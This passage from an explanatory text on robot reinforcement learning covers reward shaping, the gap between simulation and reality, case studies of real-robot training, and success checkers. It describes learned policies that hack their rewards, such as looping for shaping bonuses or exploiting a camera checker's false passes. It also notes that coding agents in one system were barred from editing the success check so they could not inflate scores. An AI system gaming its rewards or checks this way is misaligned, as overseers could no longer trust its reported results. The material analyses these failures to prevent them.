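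*F4R* (2026) extends chosen practice to simulation. It uses a robot's failures in deployment to select which situations to rebuild in simulation and where to concentrate training. In FIND and PARTS, people still limited what the robot could practice. Fang and colleagues wrote the list of eight tasks in advance, and Su and colleagues identified the parts that needed practice by watching the starting policy fail.

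## Rewards for intermediate progress, and when they change the task

A robot learns from exploration only if some of its trials earn more reward than others. A sparse reward is zero at almost every step and usually comes only when the task succeeds, so an untrained robot's trials may all earn the same reward. Suppose a task takes ten choices in a row, each between a right option and a wrong one. A robot that chooses at random gets all ten right in one of every 1,024 trials on average. At one trial a minute, it would wait an average of about 17 hours for its first reward.

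Learning is still slow after the first success. In the simplest form of Q-learning, each update passes value back by one step. If all the estimates start at zero, the first success improves only the estimate for the last action, and the robot has to repeat the sequence to improve the estimate for the action before it. In a 500-step sequence, the estimate for the first action doesn't change until the 500th success. Methods whose updates use rewards from several steps ahead pass value back faster.

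A dense reward gives the learner information at many steps, but only if the reward depends on what the robot does. The espresso robot gets −1 at every step whatever it does, so the reward can't distinguish good movements from bad ones until the trial ends.

Engineers often make a sparse reward denser by adding a shaping reward $F_t$ for intermediate progress:

$$r'_t=r_t+F_t$$

The task reward $r_t$ defines what the robot should achieve, and the shaping reward $F_t$ is meant only to speed up learning. But the robot learns to increase the sum of the two, so a poorly chosen shaping reward can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

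### A bonus worth collecting again

A peg has to reach the rim of the hole before it can go in, so an engineer might give the arm a bonus of 0.5 each time the peg touches the rim. Suppose a trial leaves time for either one insertion or three taps on the rim. Grasping the peg straight and pushing gently returns 1.2, which is 0.7 from the original reward plus 0.5 for touching the rim on the way in. Three taps earn 1.5 in bonuses. The best policy is now to grasp the peg at a tilt and tap the rim, because the arm no longer needs a good grip and the tilted grasp saves 0.1.

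Reducing the bonus $b$ is only a partial fix, because longer trials require a smaller bonus. With time for three taps, insertion is better than repeated tapping only if $0.7+b>3b$, so $b$ must be below 0.35. With time for thirty taps, $b$ must be below about 0.024, which is tiny compared with the random variation in a single trial's reward.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had this problem when they trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, they rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The part of each circle that led towards the goal earned reward, and the rest brought no penalty.

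Klassen (2016) illustrates the case with simple numbers in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step in the right direction adds an extra 3. A step forward followed by a step back therefore earns 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting or a time limit, a bicycle that keeps going back and forth will eventually collect more than 100.

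A robot can exploit some shaping rewards by standing still. Menlo's robot parked beside the carton because it received reward for being nearby. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares rewards for humanoid walking, uses the term "direct shaping" for giving the robot a score for its present situation at every step. The alternative is to reward only improvement in that score.

### Paying only for the change

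Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do this without changing the best policy. The designer assigns each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is usually higher the closer the robot is to success. When the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor in the return. The theorem is that any policy that is best with this shaping reward is also best without it, and the other way round. This is true of every potential, including a badly chosen one.

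The proof for a trial of finite length takes a few lines. Suppose the trial has three steps and passes through the situations $s_0$, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big]=\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For a trial of $N$ steps, the return with shaping is therefore

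$$G'=G+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a trial ends, this becomes $G'=G-\Phi(s_0)$. The trial starts in $s_0$ before the robot has acted, so no policy can affect $\Phi(s_0)$. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies the same.

Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, because the value of every policy in a situation $s$ falls by $\Phi(s)$. Action values in $s$ fall by the same amount, so the true advantage of each action doesn't change.

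For the peg arm, let the potential be 0.5 while the peg touches the rim and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting. Touching the rim adds 0.5 to the reward and lifting the peg off subtracts 0.5, so each tap and withdrawal adds up to zero. The peg also leaves the rim when it goes into the hole, so a successful insertion subtracts 0.5 too.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | Plus 0.5 per touch | Plus change in potential |
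|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grasp straight and push gently | 0.7 | 1.2 | **0.7** |
| Grasp at a tilt and tap three times | 0 | 1.5 | **0** |

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, adding a reward of any other form risks making a worse policy earn the most total reward. Such a reward can still be harmless in a particular task, as the plain rim bonus is here if it stays below 0.35 and the arm has time for only three taps.

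### What has to be true when a trial ends

The proof requires the shaping reward to use the same discount factor as the return. Suppose the return uses $\gamma=0.99$ but the shaping reward is just the change in potential, $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. A tap adds 0.5 to the return, and withdrawing one step later subtracts only 0.495 after discounting, so each tap and withdrawal together add 0.005. If there is no discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach an end, after which no more reward can come.

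The potential at the end of a trial can also change which ending the learner prefers. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One brings a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other brings no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, and starting from a potential of 0, the total with shaping is 110 for the first ending and 1,000 for the second, so the learner chooses the ending with no reward.

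The potential of the final situation has to be zero, so that the last step takes back whatever potential the robot has built up. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had earlier proposed, doesn't solve the problem, because the potential of the situation just before the end would remain in the sum and could mislead the learner in the same way. It is easy to get this wrong because most people would give success the highest potential.

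The rule also applies when time runs out. A situation counts as an ending in any trial that stops there, though it can keep its usual potential in trials that continue past it. Suppose the engineer raises the potential at the rim to 1 and forgets to cancel it when time runs out. An arm that rests a tilted peg on the rim and waits will finish with 1.0. Grasping straight and pushing gently returns 0.7, plus 1 in the one trial out of five that fails with the peg still on the rim. That averages 0.9, so resting the peg on the rim becomes the better policy.

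### A potential can help or mislead the learner

The theorem covers the best policy, but not how long the robot takes to find it or what policy the robot will have when training stops. A good potential can make learning much easier. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. For the peg arm, this value is 0.7 at the start, 0.8 after a straight grasp and 0.1 after a tilted one. The straight grasp then receives −0.1 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 0, and the tilted grasp receives 0 + 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. The arm can therefore learn which grasp is better before it pushes the peg.

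An engineer who knew these values would have little need to train the arm, so in practice the potential is a guess. Ng and colleagues tested a guessed potential in a simulated grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and has an 80% chance of going in the intended direction, and otherwise goes in a random one. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the learner had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag.

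A badly chosen potential can slow the robot's learning. Suppose the engineer believes that a tilted grip is better and gives it a potential of 0.5, while the start and the straight grip have a potential of 0. A tilted grasp then earns 0.5 immediately, and a straight one earns −0.1. The next push after the tilted grasp subtracts the 0.5, so the totals are still right. But even without this potential, an arm that relies on the TD error favours the tilted grasp while its value function predicts 0 everywhere. The potential widens the gap in credit from 0.1 to 0.6, so the arm learns the wrong grasp more quickly and then has more to unlearn.

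The effect of a potential depends on how the learner assigns credit. If it credits each action with all the rewards that follow, the shaping rewards from step $t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$ whichever action the robot takes. The potential then acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average direction of the policy gradient. An arm that fails every trial would get no guidance towards the rim on average, even though it receives a bonus each time it gets there. The bonus can guide an arm that uses shorter estimates, such as the TD error, because these include the gain immediately, while the later loss enters only through a value function that hasn't yet learned to predict it.

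Potential-based shaping also can't fix a wrong task reward, because it preserves the ranking of policies. With a force penalty below 0.1, the best policy still pushes hard. If a faulty sensor counts a peg lying across the hole as inserted, the robot still has an incentive to hack the reward by leaving the peg there.

### Progress rewards on physical robots

Robots were learning from progress rewards before the theorem existed. *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (Matarić, 1994), an MIT doctoral thesis, describes robots that learned to forage, or find objects and bring them home. The robots had a small set of ready-made behaviours, such as wandering safely and heading home, and learned which one to use under which conditions, so they didn't have to learn individual motor commands.

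In *Reinforcement Learning in the Multi-Robot Domain*, Matarić (1997) tested two kinds of shaping on four mobile robots that learned to forage in a noisy, changing environment. Heterogeneous reward functions rewarded several kinds of events instead of only the final goal. Progress estimators gave positive or negative reward during a behaviour, depending on whether the robot was measurably getting closer to a particular goal. This made a robot less likely to get credit for an unsuitable behaviour that happened to end well. Unlike the first bicycle reward, the progress estimators also subtracted reward for lost progress. This reduces the reward a robot can collect by going back and forth, but eliminates it only if the gains and losses cancel.

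*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested potential-based shaping on a real robot arm. Its system, FLORA, tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in camera images. A language model writes a short program that turns these positions into a progress score, which FLORA uses as the potential. An optimiser tunes the numbers in the program using five demonstrations. The researchers compared FLORA with a sparse reward, given only for success, and with ReWiND, a neural network that estimates progress from images. The arm learned with the same algorithm in each case, starting from five demonstrations for the peg and box tasks and 20 for the light bulb task. The table gives the number of successes in 20 attempts after different amounts of training.

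| Task | Reward | 20 min | 40 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Insert a peg | Success only | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Insert a peg | ReWiND | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Insert a peg | FLORA | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Open a box | Success only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a box | ReWiND | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Open a box | FLORA | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | Success only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unscrew a bulb | ReWiND | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unscrew a bulb | FLORA | 0 | 3 | 9 |

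This is strong evidence that dense rewards can save a lot of time on a real robot. It is weaker evidence for the potential-based formula, because FLORA also measures progress differently from ReWiND. The researchers tested the formula on its own only in simulation, on lever-pulling and peg-insertion tasks. In those tests, training was unstable with standard potential-based shaping, and faster and steadier with a modified version.

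Xu and colleagues attribute the instability to the telescoping sum. An arm that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment ends in a situation with a low potential, so it gets almost the same return as an arm that never grasped the object. Their modified version divides progress into milestones and adds a second potential based on a record of the highest one reached, which remains even if the arm drops the object. Because this record counts as part of the situation, the second potential also fits the theorem's formula.

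The paper's claim that this eliminates reward hacking "by construction" is too strong, even if the task reward is right. Its proof assumes a discount factor below 1 and doesn't cover trials that end. If the last step cancels the milestone potential, as Grześ's condition requires, the arm that grasped the object and then dropped it gets about the same return as the one that never grasped it. Otherwise, the arm keeps some reward for partial progress, which can change the ranking of policies. The danger is smaller than with a bonus for every touch, because the arm can reach each milestone only once per trial.

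Xu and colleagues acknowledge another problem, which arises when a peg jams and the arm has to back out before trying a different angle. Backing out lowers the progress score, so the arm immediately loses reward. It regains that reward on the next approach, so the best policy still backs out whenever that is worthwhile. But an arm whose value function doesn't yet predict that it will regain the reward may learn to keep pushing.

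## Running the trials: real machines and simulation

A good reward or a good starting policy reduces the number of trials a robot needs, but the robot still has to do some, either on a real machine or in simulation. Simulated trials take very little time or effort, but what the robot learns from them may not work on the real machine.

### What a trial costs on a real robot

Much of a real robot's time goes into preparing the next attempt. If the peg arm takes 15 seconds to attempt an insertion and 45 to put the peg back where it started, the 50 trials it needs to compare a gentle push with a hard one take 50 minutes. The arm spends only 12.5 of those minutes attempting insertions.

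Resetting the scene between trials can be harder than the task. A jammed peg has to come out, and a dropped one may have rolled under the table. If a person resets the scene, the robot can practise only while that person is there.

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes wear in unusual detail. Its small robot watches a screen through a camera and plays Atari games by moving an ordinary joystick. In early tests, screws worked loose, the plastic gears in the motors wore out, and a plastic connector broke. After the team fixed these problems, the joystick wore out because the robot's jerky movements put too much stress on it, although people use the same model for long periods without trouble.

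After the team made the movements smoother, a stuck motor could draw more and more current until someone had to restart it by hand. A program therefore checks the current continually and briefly releases any motor that draws too much. With these changes, the robot practised six games for about 145 hours in total without human intervention, and its average reward rose in every game. This task is unusually easy to run unattended, because the robot never lets go of the joystick and has no objects to put back.

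Exploration can also damage things around the robot, so engineers add limits outside the policy. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, the company's own account of training its robots around the clock, describes two. The arm gives way when it touches something unexpected, but it can't once a joint reaches the end of its range. A separate program therefore monitors the force at the wrist. If the force exceeds a threshold, the program stops the robot and replays the latest commands backwards to pull the arm away. The stop ends the trial without a success, so the policy learns to avoid it, and Humanoid reports that stops became rarer during training. But a wrist sensor may not detect an elbow hitting someone, so this limit alone doesn't make it safe to stand beside a robot that is exploring.

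Conditions may also change during long runs. In one of Humanoid's runs, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the company had kept testing the original policy alongside the new one, and the original's reward rose just as much. The increase therefore didn't show that the robot had learned. Humanoid now uses the original policy in about 10% of trials to check whether training has helped.

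### What simulation saves

A simulator stores the position and speed of every part of the robot as numbers and calculates how they change. A graphics card can do this for thousands of copies at once. To reset a copy, the computer writes the starting numbers back. The success checker can read the exact position of the peg.

*A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) lists earlier examples of how much experience robots can collect in simulation. Rudin and colleagues trained a walking policy in 20 minutes, during which their simulated robots collected 80 hours of experience. Another team collected about four and a half months of walking in a day. OpenAI took several months to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, using 13,000 years of simulated experience.

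A policy trained in one simulated world may depend on that world's errors. Suppose the simulated hole is tighter than the real one, so that after a straight grasp, a gentle push succeeds in 50% of simulated trials and a hard push in 90%. Ignoring the time penalty, which is the same for both, the gentle push returns 0.5 on average and the hard push returns 0.6 after its usual force penalty of 0.3, so the arm learns to push hard. In the real hole, the gentle push would return more, 0.8 compared with 0.6 for the hard push.

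Engineers reduce this problem by randomising the physics. Each copy gets somewhat different friction, weights, dimensions or motor strength, as Figure did with its simulated humanoids. Suppose half the copies have the tight hole and half have a loose one, in which either push succeeds 95% of the time:

| Simulated hole | Return from a gentle push | Return from a hard push |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tight | 0.5 | 0.6 |
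| Loose | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Average of both | **0.725** | **0.625** |

The arm now learns to push gently, which is right for the real hole even though neither simulated hole matches it. If the arm can sense how tight the hole is, it can raise its average to 0.775 by pushing hard only in the tight one. Training with randomised physics can therefore teach a robot to adapt to differences it can sense, or to compromise between them if it can't.

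The engineer still has to choose the mixture. If 80% of the copies had the tight hole, the hard push would again score higher, 0.61 to 0.59.

### The gap to reality

Randomisation varies the quantities a simulator already models, but it can't add an effect the simulator leaves out. If the simulator treats a cable as a rigid rod, changing the rod's weight won't teach the robot how the cable bends. Humanoid trains its manipulation policies on real robots partly because it finds grippers, objects and contact hard to simulate accurately across many settings.

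Two robots of the same design can differ enough to affect how well a policy works. Javed and colleagues trained policies on one joystick robot for six hours and then tested them on a second copy. The policies did worse in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. The policies for two of the games improved when the team let them continue learning on the new robot. An inaccurate simulator could easily differ from a real robot more than these two robots differed from each other, although Javed and colleagues didn't test policies trained in simulation.

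*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared simulation with reality on Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Three coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run computer programs, each developed a controller by trial and error. All three solved the task in simulation, but only one did on the real robot, where friction and the movement of the block varied from trial to trial. This shows that a method that finds a solution in simulation may fail to find one on a real machine. It doesn't show that policies failed to transfer from simulation, because the agents worked on the real robot directly.

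Humanoid is more optimistic and concludes that more robot time should bring real reliability close to 100%. Its policies now routinely reach a 100% success rate in simulation, and on one task the results on real robots have so far improved along the same curve. This suggests that simulation is a good guide to the early part of training, but it is weaker evidence about the last few failures, which may come from rare events that the simulator doesn't include.

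A common compromise is to choose the training method in simulation and then train the final policy on the real robot. Humanoid takes this approach, as did Smith and colleagues when they taught a robot dog to walk.

### Grasping in four months, walking in 20 minutes

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) had seven robot arms practise picking objects out of bins. The arms made 580,000 attempts over four months, in about 800 robot-hours. The reward was 1 for lifting an object, minus 0.05 for each step before the end.

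The researchers avoided most of the work of resetting the scene by having the arm drop whatever it had picked up back into the bin after each attempt. A computer checked the camera images to see whether anything had fallen, and this determined the reward. People changed the objects every four hours during the working day and left the robots alone at night and on weekends.

Random movements would almost never have picked anything up, so the team started with a simple hand-written script that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time. They switched to the learned policy once its success rate reached 50%.

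QT-Opt is a form of Q-learning. To choose among continuous movements, it draws 64 at random and keeps the six with the highest predicted values. It then draws another 64 similar to those six and picks one of the best. The search runs on the computer, so the robot doesn't have to make any extra grasps.

After training on the stored attempts, the policy had an 87% success rate at picking up objects it had never seen. Another 28,000 grasps, made by the latest version of the policy while training continued, raised this to 96%. With about 5% more data, the policy failed less than a third as often. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the new attempts helped because they exposed the policy's overoptimistic predictions.

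Smith and colleagues needed far less data for a different task. Their A1, a robot dog with 12 motorised joints, learned to walk on flat ground in about 20 minutes, in each of four runs. It also learned on a mattress, a lawn, a hiking trail and a deep layer of bark. The robot received 20 commands a second, so each run used about 20,000 steps. Rudin and colleagues' simulated robots took 14.7 million steps in a similar amount of time.

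Smith and colleagues needed fewer trials because they did more computation with each one. After every step, the computer used stored data to update the value function 20 times, while many standard methods update it once. Repeated updates on little data can make the value function's predictions overconfident, so the team added standard techniques to limit this.

The robot had no demonstrations, but it had other help. The researchers had tuned the method in simulation and restricted each joint to a limited range. Without that restriction, the simulated robot made no progress. After a fall, a separate policy from earlier work stood the robot back up. The robot also received a dense reward, which was highest at forward speeds between one and two times the target and included a small penalty for turning.

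The first version of the speed term measured speed in the direction the robot's body was facing. A robot that tipped forward and fell onto its head therefore appeared to be moving forward quickly, and the robot learned to dive. Smith and colleagues fixed this by counting only movement parallel to the ground.

### Learning with human corrections

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, brought hard assembly tasks within reach of a few hours' practice. Their system, HIL-SERL, combines demonstrations, corrections and a simple success reward:

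1. A person steers the robot for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These train a classifier that looks at camera images and decides whether the task is done. It gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises, and the person takes over with a hand controller when it gets stuck or is about to do something unrecoverable.
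4. The learner trains on equal amounts of data from two collections. One holds the demonstrations and corrections, and the other holds the robot's practice, including the corrections.

The person intervenes often at first, then less and less. Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions that carry the robot all the way to success. These would make the value function overestimate how well the robot's situation usually ends, because the robot succeeds only when a person finishes the task.

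In its final tests, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials on each individual task. Most of the tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training:

| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% |
| Pick up and plug in a USB connector | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% |
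| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% |

The imitation policies in this table also learned from human corrections. They had as many trials as HIL-SERL and roughly as much human help, so the difference comes mostly from how each method used the data. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. A perfect score in 100 trials doesn't rule out occasional failures, since a policy that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 100.

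Luo and colleagues also tested what happens with less human help:

| Human help | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Corrections were therefore necessary for the dashboard task but not for flipping an object. One likely reason is that the dashboard task requires two arms to line up several pins at once, which creates more chances for mistakes that the demonstrations don't cover.

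Other researchers have since built on HIL-SERL and compared their methods against it. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tests it on another type of arm. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that researchers now use human-corrected reinforcement learning to improve VLAs, but objects that these systems still learn the whole task by reinforcement learning, including parts that simpler methods could handle.

### Coding agents that run the experiments

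HIL-SERL needs a person beside the robot for much of its training. ENPIRE, which Xiao and colleagues developed at NVIDIA and two universities, moves most of the human work to the beginning.

In the first stage, coding agents write the safety limits, success check and scene-reset program that the robot needs to practise alone. People provide a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and comment on the results. The check for inserting pins into a box combines the camera image, the gripper's height and an estimate of the contact force. The check for fastening a zip tie uses two camera views because one alone can be misleading.

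In the second stage, the agents try to raise the success rate. They read research papers, change the training code, run it on the robot and study the recordings. They can use imitation, reinforcement learning or both. They can no longer change the success check, so they can't raise the score that way, though a policy might still pass the check without doing the task.

The team ran this on up to eight robot stations, each with its own agent. The agents tested different training recipes and copied good ideas from one another through Git, a standard tool for sharing code. In one run on the pin task, the largest gain came from keeping the reinforcement learning policy close to an imitation policy, which raised the average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Later changes, such as a different batch size, added about one point each.

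More robots produced a good policy sooner but used more robot time in total:

| Task | One robot | Eight robots | Total robot time with eight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Push-T | about 5 h | about 2 h | about 16 h |
| Insert pins | more than 1.5 h | about 40 min | about 5.3 h |

With eight robots, the agents spent more of their time reading about each other's work, so each robot stood idle for longer. The cost of running the language models also rose faster than the number of robots.

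Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on several difficult tasks, but they allow the robot up to eight retries per trial. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on only half of them would finish more than 99% of trials under this rule. The researchers point out that the attempts aren't independent and that recovering from failure is useful in practice. Still, the 99% figure doesn't mean the robot nearly always succeeds on its first attempt, and it isn't comparable with HIL-SERL's.

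### Days of practice on production tasks

Humanoid starts with a VLA trained on demonstrations and improves it with PPO on two-armed robots. The reward is mainly 1 for success, with small penalties for mistakes such as missing a grasp. Discounting makes faster successes worth more. The company reports these results:

| Task | Robot time | Success before and after | Output per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
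| Move steel rings from a bin to a conveyor | about 5 days | 60% → 67% of grasps | 291 → 412 rings |
| Pick up bottles and hand them to a person | about 3 days | 80% → 98% of trials | up 85% |
| Lift a tote with both arms | about 4 days | 78% → 99% of trials | 122 → 279 totes |

These are Humanoid's own figures on its own tasks, from an account that also advertises its products and jobs. The company's target is 99.9%, so failures on the tote task would have to fall by another factor of about ten.

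The robot gained much of its speed by executing the policy's commands faster than in the demonstrations. When the company Humanoid raised the rate by a quarter, the average reward on one task fell from about 0.8 to 0.4, because the arm pulled away before the gripper had closed. More training brought the reward back up, and the company then raised the rate again. A single jump to 1.5 times the original speed made the policy perform so badly that more training might not have fixed it.

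On the ring task, the robot practised only picking, the hardest part, but still carried out the whole task at the higher speed. The bottle policy also picked up 40% more snack cans per hour than before, although it hadn't practised with them. For small soft bags, the gain was only 13%.

#### Why an idle arm began to drift

During long training runs, the arm that wasn't doing the task sometimes slowly moved out of position. The explanation depends on how the policy produces commands.

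Humanoid's policy plans two seconds of movement at a time, but the robot normally carries out only the first 0.2 seconds before switching to a new plan. The robot continues with the old plan while the computer prepares the new one, so the policy receives the part of the old plan that the robot will carry out in the meantime. The policy should copy this part into the start of the new plan and continue smoothly from there.

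The policy learned to do both from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only the commands the robot carried out. The copied part had already come from the old plan, so copying it badly did not immediately affect the reward, and the policy gradually stopped copying it accurately.

The errors then accumulated, because each plan supplies the starting point for the next. If every new plan shifts the idle arm by a tenth of a degree, at five plans a second the arm moves 15 degrees in half a minute. The policy then receives inputs unlike any in its original training, which makes its next plan worse. Eventually the robot begins to shake and training breaks down.

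The drift was mainly a side effect of the training method rather than reward hacking. Moving the idle arm earned the robot no reward, and the success check measured what the company wanted. The drift somewhat resembles reward hacking, because Humanoid says the policy gave up smooth transitions between plans to gain short-term reward. But the underlying problem was that nothing in the training preserved a skill the policy still needed.

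The fix supports this explanation. Humanoid kept the reward unchanged and added a term to the training objective that penalises inaccurate copying, whether or not the trial succeeds. The drift didn't appear with this term.

### What reduces the number of trials

The results so far cover very different tasks:

| Source | Task | Reward | Practice on real robots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalashnikov and colleagues | Pick up unfamiliar objects | Object lifted, minus a time penalty | about 608,000 grasps | 96% |
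| Smith and colleagues | Walk | Forward speed, minus a turning penalty | 20,000 steps in 20 min | Walked on five surfaces |
| Luo and colleagues | Insert a memory card | Success classifier | 1.5 h | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Insert pins | Success check written by coding agents | about 40 min on eight robots | Near 100%, with retries |
| Javed and colleagues | Play six Atari games | Game points | 5.5 h per run | Average reward rose in every game |
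| Humanoid | Hand over bottles | Success, minus penalties for mistakes | about 3 days | 98% |

The results in the table come from different tasks, so they don't show that insertion is hundreds of times easier to learn than grasping, or that methods improved by that much between 2018 and 2024. Kalashnikov and colleagues trained on about 1,000 different objects and tested on new ones, while Luo and colleagues trained a separate policy for each assembly task. The walking and Atari results have no success rate to compare.

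Comparisons within a study are more informative. HIL-SERL varied the human help in its memory card tests but kept the learning algorithm the same. Success rose from 0% to 48% with demonstrations, and to 100% when corrections were included. Human help can therefore turn a task that a robot fails to learn into one it learns in an afternoon. The tests don't show how many trials the help saved, because nobody knows how long the robot would have needed without it.

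Automatic resets mainly save human attention, but they can also save trials if they put the robot where it needs practice. Suppose the peg arm needs 50 trials with a straight grasp to compare the two pushes. If it chooses its grasp by coin toss, it needs about 100 trials to get 50 straight ones. A reset that always leaves the peg straight above the hole cuts that to 50. ENPIRE's reset for the pin task similarly picks up a pin and holds it over the hole. But the reset program must already be able to do the first half of the task.

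Reusing old data also helps. QT-Opt, HIL-SERL and the walking robot learned repeatedly from stored trials, while PPO, which Humanoid uses, relies on recent ones. This may be one reason Humanoid's robots needed days instead of hours, though they also had a much larger network to train and cluttered containers to pick from.

Finally, the practice times leave out a lot of earlier work. Humanoid's three days came after training on demonstrations, and Smith and colleagues' 20 minutes came after they tuned the method in simulation. A factory teaching a robot a new task would have to count that work too, unless it could reuse the same model, simulator or reset program.

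## How success is measured on a physical robot

The practice runs on real robots all relied on a success checker, the person, sensor, rule or model that decides how well a trial went. Checking success is easy in a simulator because the computer stores the position and angle of every object, so a program can check whether a peg is in a hole by comparing a few numbers. A physical robot has no such record of the objects around it, so its checker has to infer success from camera images, joint angles and force readings.

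*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods of judging robot behaviour. It describes the usual check in simulation as a goal predicate, a true-or-false test of where the objects end up. The check takes almost no computation, so researchers use the same test to score benchmarks, filter training data and supply rewards. But it needs the exact position of each object, which cameras can only estimate.

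### What the engineer wants and what the learner receives

Three things can come apart on a real robot:

- **The intended outcome** is what the engineer wants, such as a fully seated peg and two undamaged parts.
- **The reward as designed** is the formula. For the peg arm, it is 1 for an insertion, minus 0.1 for a straight grasp and 0.3 for a hard push.
- **The reward as measured** is the number that reaches the learner, with the checker's verdict in place of the actual insertion.

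The robot learns only from the measured reward, so an engineer has to check both the reward formula and the measurements that go into it. If the formula ignores scratches, the arm may scratch the parts, even with a better camera. The camera system may also register an insertion when the peg is lying beside the hole, and changing the weights in the formula won't fix that.

A simulator's exact measurements remove only measurement error. Wan and colleagues point out that a robot can pass a test on the final state and still fail the task, for example by doing something dangerous on the way. Some simulated benchmarks check safety separately from success, and in those benchmarks, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

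### A camera that can't see the hole

Suppose a camera decides whether the peg is in. After a straight grasp, it sees the hole clearly and is always right. After a tilted grasp, the gripper blocks its view, and the checker passes 90% of failed attempts. It never rejects a real insertion. If $p$ is the true chance of success and $f$ is the false-pass rate, the share of failures that the checker passes, then the measured success rate is

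$$\tilde p=p+(1-p)f$$

A tilted grasp with a gentle push succeeds 10% of the time, but its measured success rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. It incurs no penalties for time or force, so its measured return is also 0.91.

| Grasp | Push | True success | True return | Measured success | Measured return |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight | Gentle | 0.80 | **0.70** | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Straight | Hard | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
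| Tilted | Gentle | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.91 | **0.91** |
| Tilted | Hard | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The arm will learn to tilt the peg and push gently, which fails nine times out of ten. More trials only reinforce this mistake, because it produces a higher measured return.

The tilted grasp with a gentle push overtakes the straight one when

$$0.1+0.9f>0.7,\quad\text{that is, if } f>\tfrac{2}{3}$$

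The tilted grasp's measured success rate is 0.64 when the checker's false-pass rate is 60%, and the arm still learns the right behaviour. If the false-pass rate rises to 70%, the grasp's measured success rate becomes 0.73 and the arm learns the wrong behaviour. The checker doesn't have to be perfect, but a small change in its error rate can change which behaviour the robot learns.

The effect of these errors also depends on whether their rate varies with what the robot does. If the checker passed the same fraction $f$ of failures after every grasp, the true difference of 0.7 between the two success rates would shrink to $0.7(1-f)$. The straight grasp would still earn the higher reward until that difference fell below its time penalty of 0.1, which happens when $f$ is about 86%. Evenly spread errors mostly slow learning, because smaller differences take more trials to detect, while errors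 that favour one behaviour raise its measured reward and so train the arm towards it.

### People as checkers

People can judge almost any task, and Wan and colleagues consider human judgments the closest to what the designer intended. But each judgment takes human effort, and people often give only one per trial. In a method called reward sketching, a person draws a curve along a recording, with values between 0 and 1, to show how far the robot has progressed at each moment. A model trained on a small set of these curves can then score a much larger collection of recordings.

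People can judge only what they can see. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies from people's choices between pairs of short clips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). A reward model learned to predict which clip a person would judge better, and the policy learned to raise the predicted reward.

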